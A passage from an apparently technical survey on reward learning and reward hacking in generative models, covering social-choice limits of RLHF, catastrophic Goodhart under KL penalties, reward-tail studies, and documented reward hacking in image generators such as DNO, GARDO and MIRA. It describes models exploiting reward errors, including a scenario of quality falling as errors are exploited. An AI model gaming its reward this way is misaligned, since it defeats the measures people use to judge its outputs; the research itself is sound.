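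Matching makes more sense when the outputs are supposed to represent a population, as when someone asks a language model what people think about a question. It is also useful when one user receives several images. If 70 percent of images are A, a batch of four contains both kinds 75 percent of the time. If 99.2 percent are A, that falls to 3 percent, and a user who wanted B would rarely see it.

### When people disagree

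Fitting one reward to many people's choices is a form of voting. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) present a theorem that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks outputs by the Borda rule, given unlimited comparisons and a network that can represent any reward. The Borda rule ranks outputs by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative.

The Borda rule favours outputs that few people dislike. Suppose that 60 percent of people rank a bold picture first, a tidy one second and a clumsy one third, while the other 40 percent rank the tidy one first, the clumsy one second and the bold one third. The bold picture wins 60 percent of its comparisons with each of the others. The tidy picture wins 40 percent of its comparisons with the bold one and all of those with the clumsy one, averaging 70 percent. The tidy picture therefore gets the higher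 reward, although most people prefer the bold one. Without comparisons involving the clumsy picture, the bold one would have ranked first. The way a reward ranks two images therefore depends on which other images were in the dataset, even if everyone has seen both.

A majority can also outvote a minority that cares much more. Suppose that 60 percent of people favour A by 2 units of utility and 40 percent favour B by 8, and that each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model. The 60 percent choose A with probability σ(2), or 88 percent of the time, while the others almost always choose B. Overall, people choose A 53 percent of the time, which gives it a reward advantage of 0.11. But average utility favours B by 2 units (0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 2). The minority's choices can't show how much more it cares, because someone who favours B by 8 units chooses it almost every time anyway. The data would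 look the same if everybody favoured A by 0.11 units, so no method can tell from a single choice per person that B has the higher average utility.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad this can get by defining distortion as the worst-case ratio, over all populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and β (here not the tilt strength) measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. The example corresponds to β = 8. If each person gets zero utility from the image they like less, average utility is 0.15 for A and 0.40 for B, so the ratio for choosing A is 2.7.

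The next table gives their bounds for large β. Nash learning, the main alternative to RLHF in the paper, uses no reward and instead seeks a distribution of outputs that no other permitted distribution beats in a vote. The last column applies when the new distribution must stay within some KL divergence of the base model, in which case RLHF's solution is a tilt of the base model.

| | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
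|---|---|---|
| Any method, one choice per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF | Between about β and a multiple of β² | Can grow exponentially with β |

If the two outputs in a comparison aren't drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound at any given β. These are worst cases, however, and Nash learning doesn't always do better. In the example with A and B, it would also choose A, which wins 53 percent of the votes.

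*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues that shares an author with the original paper, defends RLHF. It attributes the exponential growth to a mismatch between the outputs that people compared and those that the base model produces. For a version of RLHF that clips rewards to a limited range, distortion in a representative case is of order β × B, apart from logarithmic factors, where B bounds the log ratio between the two distributions. If the distributions match, distortion is of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. A mismatch can do harm because comparisons with the clumsy picture, for example, push the bold picture below the tidy one even if the base model never makes clumsy pictures.

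The reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, shows that disagreement alone doesn't cause the exponential loss. Its plain-language summary also says that, with matching distributions, RLHF can be nearly as useful on average as the best possible model, but the theorem is weaker than that. At β = 8, even the optimal method can lose three-quarters of the achievable utility in the worst case.

Image generators may often fall outside the favourable case, because developers usually apply a published reward model to a new generator. HPSv2 was trained on people's comparisons of images from DALL·E 2, CogView2 and early versions of Stable Diffusion, whereas Guo and colleagues used it to fine-tune FLUX.2-Klein. HPSv3 uses newer images, which reduces this mismatch, but only until the next generation of models. The theorems also treat each prompt's outputs as a fixed list, each with its own reward,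 so they can't be used to predict how well a reward network generalises to images unlike its training data.

### Choice and wellbeing

Even someone whose choices fit the model perfectly may choose an image that serves them badly. A person furnishing a bedroom might prefer the more vivid of two prints at first sight and tire of it within a month. Preference datasets record only the immediate choice. The attractiveness of a subject can also affect judgments of image quality, as in Mannering and colleagues' study, where people ranked faces they found more attractive as better images.

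*RLHS* (2025) addresses this problem for language models. An evaluator who rates an answer immediately has to predict its consequences, and the answer itself can influence that prediction. For example, a shopping chatbot that wrongly claims a product has some feature may get a good rating from a customer who hasn't yet bought it. The paper's method simulates the consequences before asking for the rating. Models trained this way did better on users' underlying utility than models trained on immediate ratings, although much of the feedback came from AI systems in place of people. A month of looking at a print is harder to simulate, but a developer could record which images users keep, print or publish.

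### The average rater and this user

A reward learned from many people's pooled choices describes what Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical user", whose tastes best explain everyone's choices. This user's tastes vary with the dataset. The percentages below show how often each reward model correctly predicted people's choices on two test sets. HPS here is the first version, which learned from choices by Discord users.

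| | Pick-a-Pic test | ImageReward test |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 70.5 | 62.8 |
| ImageReward | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| HPS | 66.7 | 60.8 |

Scores in different columns aren't comparable, because the Pick-a-Pic test gives partial credit for ties and random guessing scores 56.8 on it. But PickScore and ImageReward each did best on choices from their own source. This may be because the people choosing had different tastes and instructions, though Kirstain and colleagues point out that the models also differ in size and in the amount and kind of training data.

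Giving people different outputs can serve them better than any single compromise. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example in which two equally large groups each get a utility of 1 from their own favourite and 0 from the other group's. Any single distribution of outputs has an average utility of ½, while giving each group its favourite raises the average to 1. The paper's algorithm learns from one comparison per user and handles overlapping groups. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, its average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The algorithm requires knowing which groups a user belongs to, and it helps little if membership is unrelated to taste.

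With enough choices from one person, a developer can fit a reward to that person alone, but most people have never recorded that many. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) does this for the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most comparisons, holding out 50 comparisons from each user to test the predictions.

Steering can use a different reward for each user, while fine-tuning loses what *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) calls option value. A generator tilted towards one weighting of goals produces fewer of the outputs that someone with other goals would choose. The paper calculates this loss relative to an ideal system that keeps every possible output available and picks the best one for each user, so the loss is larger than any practical sampler could recover.

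### The prompt and what the user meant

A prompt rarely contains everything its writer has in mind. Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to predict which images Pick-a-Pic users had chosen, and they were right 68.0 percent of the time, not far above the 56.8 percent for random guessing. The researchers think this is because outsiders don't know the user's context, idea and motivation. Differences in taste could produce the same result, and separating the two explanations would require telling some of the outsiders what the user had in mind. PickScore was right 70.5 percent of the time, slightly more often than the outsiders, but with 500 test examples the difference could be due to chance.

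Datasets with hired annotators lose this information because the person who judges is never the person who asked. Rewriting the prompts removes more of it. One prompt in DiffusionDB asks for a Star Wars portrait of the actor Robert Redford as the character Jacen Solo, and ChatGPT's version for HPD v2 keeps the character but leaves out Redford. Annotators who ranked images for the new prompt could not have known that a likeness of Redford mattered. Their choices were accurate for the new prompt, and the reward was trained on that prompt rather than the original.

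One user who types "a dog on a beach" may want a picture for a calendar, while another needs an ordinary snapshot for a leaflet on keeping dogs safe near the sea. The raters would probably favour golden light and a handsome dog, which suits the calendar but not the leaflet. A reward that takes only the prompt and the image gives an image the same score for both users, and more comparisons of the same kind would not change that. The users have to supply the missing information by writing a longer prompt or, if the tilt has left enough variety, choosing among several images.

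## Catastrophic Goodhart: when a KL penalty fails to contain reward errors

A learned reward is wrong about some images, and developers rely on the KL penalty to limit the damage. They hope the reward is fairly accurate on the base model's usual outputs, so a model that stays close to the base will seldom produce outputs the reward badly overrates. Whether this works depends on how large the rare errors are and whether they favour bad outputs.

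### Utility plus error

The reward for an output x is r(x) = u(x) + e(x), where u(x) is the output's utility, meaning how good it really is for the person who asked for it, and e(x) is the reward's error. A developer can compute only the sum.

In the benign case, utility and error are independent across the base model's outputs, and both follow normal distributions. Since exp(λ r) = exp(λ u) × exp(λ e), the tilt acts on the two parts separately and reweights utility exactly as an error-free reward would. Tilting a normal distribution moves its mean by λ times its variance. If both variances are 1 and λ = 2, average utility and average error each rise by 2, so average reward rises by 4. As long as the variances are equal, half of the gain in average reward is a gain in utility, whatever the value of λ.

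The KL divergence is 2 nats for each part, or 4 in total. With an error-free reward, the same 4 nats would allow λ = 2.83 and a utility gain of 2.83. Some of the KL divergence therefore goes to increasing the error instead of utility, but more tilting always increases utility.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that if a reward's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ², no method can raise the average reward by more than √(2σ² × KL). In the example, this limit is √(2 × 2 × 4) = 4, which the tilt reaches.

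### Heavy tails

In the best-known wording of Goodhart's law, when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* how extreme this can become under a KL penalty. They write about RLHF for language models, but their main theorem concerns only the distribution of rewards, so it applies to any generator.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding b shrinks more slowly than exp(−sb) for every positive s. By the theorem, if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite average, some distribution of outputs has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the base as close to zero as you like. If the heavy tail comes from the error and utility is light-tailed, the higher reward brings no gain in utility. Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic Goodhart.

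The proof constructs such a distribution by raising the probability of exceeding a high threshold b to c/b, for some constant c. The relative probabilities of the outputs on each side of the threshold stay the same. Each output above the threshold has a value of at least b, so the added probability raises the average by about c or more. As b grows, the KL divergence shrinks to zero.

Suppose the error exceeds b with probability 1/b², for any b of at least 1. It then exceeds one million once in 10¹² outputs. Raising this to one output in a thousand adds at least 1,000 to the average reward (about 2,000, in fact, because errors above one million average two million). The KL divergence is

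0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × log(0.999) ≈ 0.0197

or about 0.02 nats. If utility is independent of the error, its average doesn't change at all. Even without independence, Mroueh's limit applied to a normally distributed utility with variance 1 allows a change of at most 0.2. Choosing a threshold of one billion and a probability of one in ten thousand is better still by the penalised objective, since the reward rises by about 200,000 for 0.003 nats.

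The next table shows how much the same change costs with other tails.

| Chance that the error exceeds b | KL cost of putting 0.1% of outputs above one million | The tilt exists for |
|---|---|---|
| 1/b² | 0.02 nats | no λ above 0 |
| exp(−√b) | 1 nat | no λ above 0 |
| exp(−b) | 1,000 nats | λ below 1 |
| Normal, variance 1 | about 500 million nats | every λ |

The first two tails are heavy and the others are light. With the exponential tail, each extra unit of reward takes about one nat of KL divergence, whereas with heavy tails the divergence needed per unit falls towards zero as the errors get larger.

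### When there is no tilted distribution

For a heavy-tailed reward, Z is infinite at every positive λ, because exp(λ r) grows faster than the probability of r shrinks. So no tilted distribution exists, and the penalised objective has no maximum. An earlier example, the reward +0.15(x − 2)², has an exponential tail, so Z became infinite only once λ reached about 6.8.

Importance sampling still returns an output in this case, without a warning. With the 1/b² tail, the largest reward error among 1,000 draws is typically around 38, and at λ = 1 that draw usually has nearly all the weight. The maximum grows with the number of draws, so the results never converge.

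It isn't clear what training would do in this situation. Kwa and colleagues note that their low-KL distributions are only one family with very high reward, and that an optimiser might find others that also raise utility. They are more pessimistic about developers who hold the KL divergence fixed, though they argue this informally rather than prove it. They imagine a model that can adjust the quality of its ordinary outputs, how often it exploits an error, and how large the exploited errors are. Once the errors are enormous, exploiting them less often reduces reward a lot, while lowering quality reduces it only a little, so quality falls first.

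Keeping only outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold, instead of tilting, doesn't avoid the problem. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average utility returns to the base model's level as the threshold rises, because a very high reward then almost always comes from a very large error. Best-of-N behaves similarly. In the benign example, the highest-reward output of 1,000 has a utility about 2.3 above average, but with the 1/b² error the gain is less than 0.1.

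El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same kind of selection and find that the result depends on how heavy the error's tail is relative to utility's. If utility has the heavier tail, the reward tracks utility very closely among the top outputs, a case that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls benign Goodhart. If utility has a fixed range and the error follows a power law, average utility first rises with stricter selection, then falls back to its initial value. A high overall correlation between reward and utility offers little protection. By their rough estimate for power-law errors, safely selecting the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995, and with a correlation of 0.9 one should keep about half of the candidates.

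### Errors that depend on utility

The theorem that very high rewards are possible with only a small KL divergence doesn't assume that utility and error are independent, but the reassuring results do. In the benign case, independence allowed the tilt to act on utility as if there were no error.

Suppose utility and the error are still normal, but the error has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.75 with utility, so the reward tends to overrate worse images. At λ = 2, the average reward again rises by 4 and the KL divergence is again 4 nats, but average utility falls by 1 instead of rising by 2. Someone watching only the reward and the KL divergence could not tell the two cases apart.

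This reward is easier to detect than one that fails only on rare outputs, because it already disagrees with utility on ordinary ones. As λ increases, average utility changes at a rate equal to the covariance of utility and reward under the current tilted distribution. A weak tilt therefore raises average utility if the two are positively correlated in the base model, but further tilting lowers it once the covariance turns negative. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result called Goldilocks' law. However little information a developer gives about the true objective, some proxy reward improves on the present situation if the optimisation pressure, the paper's term for λ, is low enough. The paper also concludes that unlimited optimisation of such a proxy leads to catastrophe.

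Even light-tailed errors that average zero at every level of utility can stop average utility from growing under strong selection. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which utility is normal with variance 1, and the reward is wrong only for outputs with utilities between −1 and 1, where its errors are normal with variance 4. A very high reward is then more likely to come from a large error on a mediocre output than from high utility. As selection strengthens, average utility approaches 1 (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0), whereas with independent light-tailed errors it could grow without limit.

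The worst case in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's analysis has the same structure. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of utility, but its tail is heavier for worse outputs. As selection becomes stricter, average utility falls without limit.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open language reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's rewards on random tokens and Starling's on the generated texts looked roughly normal. Starling's rewards on random tokens had heavier tails than a normal distribution, but were consistent with both light-tailed and heavy-tailed distributions.

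Random draws seldom reach the extreme tail, so they also ran an adversarial search for token sequences that Starling rated highly. The highest-rated sequence was so improbable that a model producing it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from Llama, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. This is the opposite of catastrophic Goodhart, in which a model gets a huge reward with almost no KL divergence.

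Kwa and colleagues conclude that the rewards are consistent with light tails, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, although they could not search all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Other researchers had already found that optimising a reward model too hard lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and utility are dependent. If so, reward hacking can occur in practice without heavy-tailed errors.

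Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They then trained a language model to attack a newer one, Skywork-Reward-V2, with token sequences that need not be meaningful text. Under a KL penalty, the rewards had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. This does not make them heavy-tailed, since an exponential tail is also heavier than a normal one, but it shows that optimisation can find a part of the tail that ordinary samples miss. Both studies tested language reward models, so they are only indirect evidence about PickScore, ImageReward or the HPS models.

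### What a bounded reward repairs

With a bounded reward, the tilt always exists. Mroueh shows that if a reward lies between −B and B, its average can rise by at most B√(2 × KL), so a tiny KL divergence can no longer produce an unlimited reward. He adds that most reward models have no built-in maximum, because their last layer is linear. An image reward model still has some maximum, but it may be far above the reward of any ordinary image.

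Giving the error a maximum helps very little if that maximum is large. Suppose the 1/b² error stops at one million and utility is independent of it, with variance 1. The tilt that uses 4 nats of KL divergence then has a λ of about 0.000026. It raises average reward by about 160,000 but average utility by only about 0.00003, compared with 2 in the benign case. If the error stops at 10 instead, λ = 1 raises utility by 1 and the error by about 7.6, using 4.3 nats. This is usable, although nearly 90 percent of the KL divergence still comes from the error.

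A bound also doesn't correct the order in which the reward ranks outputs, so the tilt can still favour the worse of two images, as *GARDO* (2025) notes for fine-tuned diffusion models. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives an example with three outputs. The base model produces two ordinary outputs 49 percent of the time each, and 2 percent of the time it produces a "hack", whose spurious feature earns it the highest reward. Because the hack is so rare, reward and acceptability are positively correlated in the base model. If the hack's reward were 1 point above that of the better ordinary output, the hack would become the more likely of the two once λ passed 3.2.

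Clipping the reward at a moderate level would give the hack and the best ordinary outputs the same reward, so the tilt would keep their original proportions. But clipping also removes real differences. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent, whose true profits are heavy-tailed. Clipped rewards would treat all losses beyond the clipping level as equally bad.

### Penalties other than KL divergence

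The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its base probability, and a logarithm grows slowly. The χ² divergence averages the square of that ratio over the base distribution and subtracts 1. For the shift with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, the χ² divergence is about one million.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use it to prove a guarantee that needs only a positive correlation ρ between reward and utility in the base model, not independence. Measuring both gains in standard deviations of the base model, the guarantee is

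utility gain ≥ (reward gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)) / ρ

The square root is the most that the part of the reward unrelated to utility could have added to the reward gain. In the benign example, ρ is 0.71. If χ² is 1, a reward gain of 1 guarantees a utility gain of at least 0.41, but a gain of 0.7 does not guarantee any utility gain. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and RLHF, Laidlaw and colleagues found that χ² penalties often gave higher true reward than KL penalties and were less sensitive to the penalty's strength.

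*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) makes a similar recommendation for rewards learned from limited data. If a reward's mean squared error is 0.01 on the base model's outputs, its average error on a new distribution can be as large as √((1 + χ²) × 0.01). This bound is 0.14 when χ² is 1 and 100 when χ² is one million. A χ² penalty directly offsets the χ² term in this bound.

Zhang and colleagues study the Rényi divergences, a family whose order α sets how heavily they penalize large probability ratios. Order 1 is the KL divergence, and order 2 is log(1 + χ²). With order 2, the best distribution multiplies the base probability by an amount proportional to r(x) − h, where h is a threshold, and removes every output whose reward is below h. These can include ordinary outputs, which the tilt would keep. The weight of an extreme output grows linearly with its reward instead of exponentially.

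They prove that, for any order above 1, a fixed divergence allows only a limited rise in average reward if the tail shrinks at least as fast as exp(−b^θ) for some positive θ. This covers the second row of the table above but not the 1/b² error. That error has infinite variance, so order 2 narrowly fails to contain it, though order 3 would succeed. The theorem limits only the reward, so utility can still fall if worse outputs receive higher rewards.

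In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues made a language reward heavy-tailed by raising it to the power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign, which leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged. With a KL penalty, scores from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed during training. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they rose and levelled off. Every run used a penalty coefficient of 1, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so some of the stability may come from a stronger penalty rather than from the form of the Rényi divergence.

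## Reward hacking in trained and steered image generators

Image generators give more direct evidence of reward hacking than the language models tested in the studies of reward tails, because anyone can look at a highly rewarded picture and see what is wrong with it. *Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation* (2024) describes the effects of giving a reward an extremely large weight in training. ImageReward adds fine-grained noise, HPSv2.1 repeats the objects in the prompt and oversaturates the colours, and PickScore mutes the colours. CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, leads the generator to write the words of the prompt into the image.

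What we can learn about tilting from reward-hacked images depends on the method that produced them. Some methods maximise the reward alone, and most of the well-documented failures come from these. Others add a KL penalty, which makes the tilted distribution their ideal solution, although training may not reach it. Feynman–Kac steering and DAS try to sample from the tilted distribution.

### Training on a reward that ignores most of the picture

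*GARDO*, from December 2025, describes training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw legible text. A text-recognition program reads each image, and the reward is 1 minus the share of characters that need correcting. The training algorithm, GRPO, generates 24 images for a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Other runs used the GenEval score as the reward. Training did not use HPSv3 or PickScore.

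| | Training reward | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, text | 0.58 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 22.05 | 19.4 |
| Uniform KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 22.45 | 21.3 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 22.41 | 21.6 |
| Base model, GenEval | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.9 |
| Uniform KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.7 |
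| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 25.0 |

Training without a penalty made the text accurate but the pictures noisy, with blurred backgrounds. The reward depends only on the text, so nothing kept the rest of the picture as it was. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) reports the same kind of decline in image quality on both tasks without a KL penalty. With PickScore as the reward, removing the penalty did not lower the quality scores, probably because they overlap with PickScore, but the images lost their variety.

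The uniform penalty (λ = 100) kept both preference scores slightly above the base model's, but the training reward rose more slowly. *GARDO* explains that the penalty applies to every image, including those whose high rewards are justified. It also grows as the model moves away from the fixed reference, until it cancels much of the reward's effect. Finally, it discourages exploration. The ideal solution keeps the base model's proportions among images with equal rewards, so a good kind of image that the base model rarely makes stays rare.

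This last complaint is an objection to the tilt. It is fair if the base model's proportions are accidental, but those proportions also preserve the qualities that the reward does not measure.

Some of the penalty's benefit may come from slower training. With another algorithm, DiffusionNFT, and a fixed penalty, the GenEval score rose from 0.72 after 400 steps to 0.90 after 1,200. Over the same period, HPSv3 fell from 11.5 to 10.0, and PickScore fell from 22.5 to 22.0, below the base model's 22.4. The model was still changing after 400 steps, so it had not reached the reward-tilted distribution by then.

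GRPO also normally divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, which magnifies meaningless differences when all the images are about equally good. If the standard deviation is 0.01, this has the same effect as multiplying λ by 100 for that prompt. The table's runs with no penalty or a uniform penalty skip this step. Including it made the damage slightly worse, lowering the HPSv3 score for unpenalised text training from 8.32 to 8.11.

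### Penalising only suspicious images

*GARDO* applies the KL penalty only to images whose training reward looks too high compared with their scores from other reward models. For each image, it calculates the share of the batch that the image beats on the training reward, then subtracts the average of the shares it beats on two other models, an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. The difference is the image's "uncertainty". For example, an image that beats 90 percent of the batch on the training reward, but only 20 percent on aesthetics and 30 percent on ImageReward, has an uncertainty of 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65. The penalty applies to the images with the highest uncertainty, about 10 percent of them.

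*GARDO* also replaces its reference model with the current model at least every 100 steps. Repeated tilts by the same reward add up, so a penalty towards a moving reference sets no fixed limit on how far the model can move from the original. Because *GARDO* maximises the reward with a selective KL penalty and a moving reference, its ideal solution is not a tilt of the base model at a chosen λ. Finally, it strengthens the training signal for good images that differ from the others in their group.

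GARDO matched the unpenalised runs on the training reward and avoided most of the damage. Its HPSv3 score still ended below the base model's on the GenEval task, and fell to 9.51 after 1,400 steps of text training. GARDO also helped with prompts outside the training range. After training on scenes with one to nine objects, the model drew exactly ten objects 38 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent without a penalty and 1 percent for the base model.

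All of this evidence comes from automatic scores. The diversity measure uses the same image network as the training bonus for variety, so the high diversity on GenEval partly results from training on the measure.

Later results on uniform penalties are mixed. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) trained a FLUX.2 model on four rewards at once and found that a moderate KL penalty reduced early reward hacking and improved the final score on GenEval2, the main task. But *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on preference pairs for legible text, and image quality declined noticeably even with a KL penalty.

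### Searching for a better starting noise

Reward hacking can also occur when the model's weights stay fixed. In noise optimisation, the sampler generates an image, calculates how a change in the random noise would affect the reward, adjusts the noise, and repeats. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studies direct noise optimisation (DNO), a leading version that maximises the reward while keeping the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise. When the reward was an aesthetic predictor and the prompt asked for a picture of a fly, DNO produced a high-scoring image with no fly in it. It produced almost black images when the reward was darkness.

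Restricting the noise doesn't prevent this, because even a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image. MIRA therefore tries to penalise changes in the image. Its intended penalty is the KL divergence between the images that the adjusted noise can lead to and those that the original noise can lead to. This is infeasible to compute, so MIRA substitutes

sum over steps of σ_t² × (|original score|² − |new score|²)

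Here σ_t² is the noise variance at a step, and the scores are taken along the original and new denoising paths. The substitute can be negative, so it is only loosely a KL divergence. The experiments also adjust the noise at every step, so each noise setting produces a single image, and the true KL divergence between two different images would be infinite.

MIRA maximises the reward with a penalty for departing from what one particular noise pattern would have produced. Because the penalty does not measure departure from the base distribution, the solution is not the reward-tilted distribution.

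The next table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 45 animal prompts, with the aesthetic predictor as the reward. The last column shows how the language model GPT-4o chose between each method's images and ordinary ones.

| | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | Preferred to ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 5.37 | – | – |
| Best of 50 | 6.11 | 24.1 | 56% |
| DNO | 9.04 | 23.0 | 42% |
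| MIRA | 5.65 | 26.0 | 60% |

DNO raised the reward by 3.7 points, yet GPT-4o preferred the ordinary images more often than not. MIRA raised it by only 0.3, less than half the gain from picking the best of 50 images. Much of MIRA's protection against reward hacking therefore comes from optimising the reward far less. GPT-4o was also instructed to avoid oversaturated and unnatural images, which are typical of DNO.

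Zhai, Singh and colleagues asked 100 volunteers which of two images they would rather receive for a given prompt, and counted a tie as half a win. MIRA won 80.3 percent of comparisons with DNO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the aesthetic reward, but only 55.75 percent on SDXL with HPSv2 as the reward. This may be because HPSv2, unlike the aesthetic predictor, takes the prompt into account, so ignoring the prompt lowers the reward. The volunteers compared MIRA with other noise-optimisation methods, so the study doesn't show that they would prefer its images to ordinary ones.

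### Rewards that overlook broken objects

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of different rewards on Janus-Pro, an autoregressive generator that produces an image as a sequence of small pieces, predicting each from the pieces before it. Because Janus-Pro is not a diffusion model, the training results may not carry over fully to diffusion models. The experiment varied the reward but not the strength of a KL penalty, so it is about maximising a reward rather than sampling from the reward-tilted distribution.

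Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures, and HPS scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Training on an object detector, Grounding DINO, produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects, with lower aesthetic scores. Distorted objects appeared with all the rewards, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Training on HPS and the detector together only partly reduced these problems.

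GPT-4o's ratings suggest that HPS training was not always harmful overall. GPT-4o rated the 1-billion-parameter model higher on prompt consistency, realism and aesthetics after the training. The 7-billion-parameter model is a clearer case of reward hacking. Its aesthetic rating rose from 0.55 to 0.65, but its realism rating fell from 0.55 to 0.47 and its consistency rating fell slightly.

Hong and colleagues also tested the reward models directly on 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but only one had visible artifacts. In the table, a tie counts as half correct when calculating accuracy.

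| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS did little better than chance, and Aesthetic Score rated the flawed image higher more than half the time. Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward for this purpose. The reward is the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. They refined the question's wording automatically, using about 200 labelled images. The 80 percent figure is optimistic if any of those images also appear in the test pairs.

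Adding ArtifactReward to HPS when training the smaller model raised the realism rating GPT-4o gave the model's images from 0.45 to 0.58 and lowered the aesthetic rating from 0.61 to 0.55. But ArtifactReward scores the flawed image higher in about one pair in five, so longer training could exploit its errors too.

### From maximising a reward to tilting by it

Unpenalised training on the text reward blurred backgrounds, but the exact tilt by the same reward would preserve them, however large λ is. Suppose one in ten of the base model's images has perfect text. As λ grows, the tilt approaches the base distribution restricted to those images, so its backgrounds would be about as sharp as theirs. Its KL divergence from the base distribution never exceeds log 10, or 2.3 nats.

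A preference model rarely gives two images exactly the same reward, so a strong tilt by it keeps moving towards the highest-reward images that the base model can produce. Suppose that images like DNO's, with rewards 3.7 points above ordinary ones, make up one in a billion of the base model's outputs, and ignore everything in between. At λ = 1, the tilt raises their share to about one in 25 million. Near λ = 5.6 they are as common as ordinary images, and at λ = 10 almost nothing else remains. The crossover comes at

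λ = log(odds against the high-reward images) / (their reward advantage)

If the images were as rare as one in 10¹⁰⁰, the crossover would come near λ = 62. A search like DNO's finds such images without revealing how rare they are, so its failures don't show the λ at which the tilt would fail too. The tilt can fail this way even without the heavy-tailed errors that cause catastrophic Goodhart.

The test on pairs of images applies more directly to tilting, because it tests the reward rather than the method that uses it. For one prompt, HPS scored the clean image 0.3293 and the flawed one 0.3362. The exact tilt would raise the odds of the flawed image relative to the clean one by 0.7 percent at λ = 1, double them at λ = 100, and multiply them by about 1,000 at λ = 1,000.

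*Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (Kim, Gouk and Hospedales, 2025) compares DNO with DAS, whose samples follow the reward-tilted distribution in the limit of infinitely many particles (*Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, 2026). With PickScore as the reward on Stable Diffusion 1.5, DNO raised PickScore from 0.218 to 0.289 and DAS raised it to 0.258 (these are the usual scores divided by 100). On ImageReward, which neither method used, the base model scored 0.34, DNO 0.40 and DAS 0.87. DNO therefore gained more than DAS on PickScore but less on ImageReward, as expected if it exploits errors specific to PickScore.

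But the human ratings don't match it. In a blind test, 16 people ranked images from DNO, DAS and a new method by Kim, Gouk and Hospedales. DNO's average rank was 2.04 and DAS's was 2.15, where 1 is best. This difference is small, and DNO took about four times as long per image in a timing test with HPSv2 as the reward. When Zhai, Singh and colleagues compared DAS with MIRA at equal running time, GPT-4o chose DAS on 28 of 45 prompts for the aesthetic reward, but MIRA did much better for the brightness and darkness rewards. Neither comparison shows that DAS, with at most 16 particles, was close to the exact tilt.

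### Smaller tilts and earlier stopping

A smaller λ is the simplest remedy, but the reward alone doesn't show when λ has become too large. MIRA's penalty has the same problem. When it was weak, the reward rose but images matched their prompts less well, and when it was strong, the reward hardly improved. Zhai, Singh and colleagues used penalty strengths from 0.2 to 1, depending on the reward.

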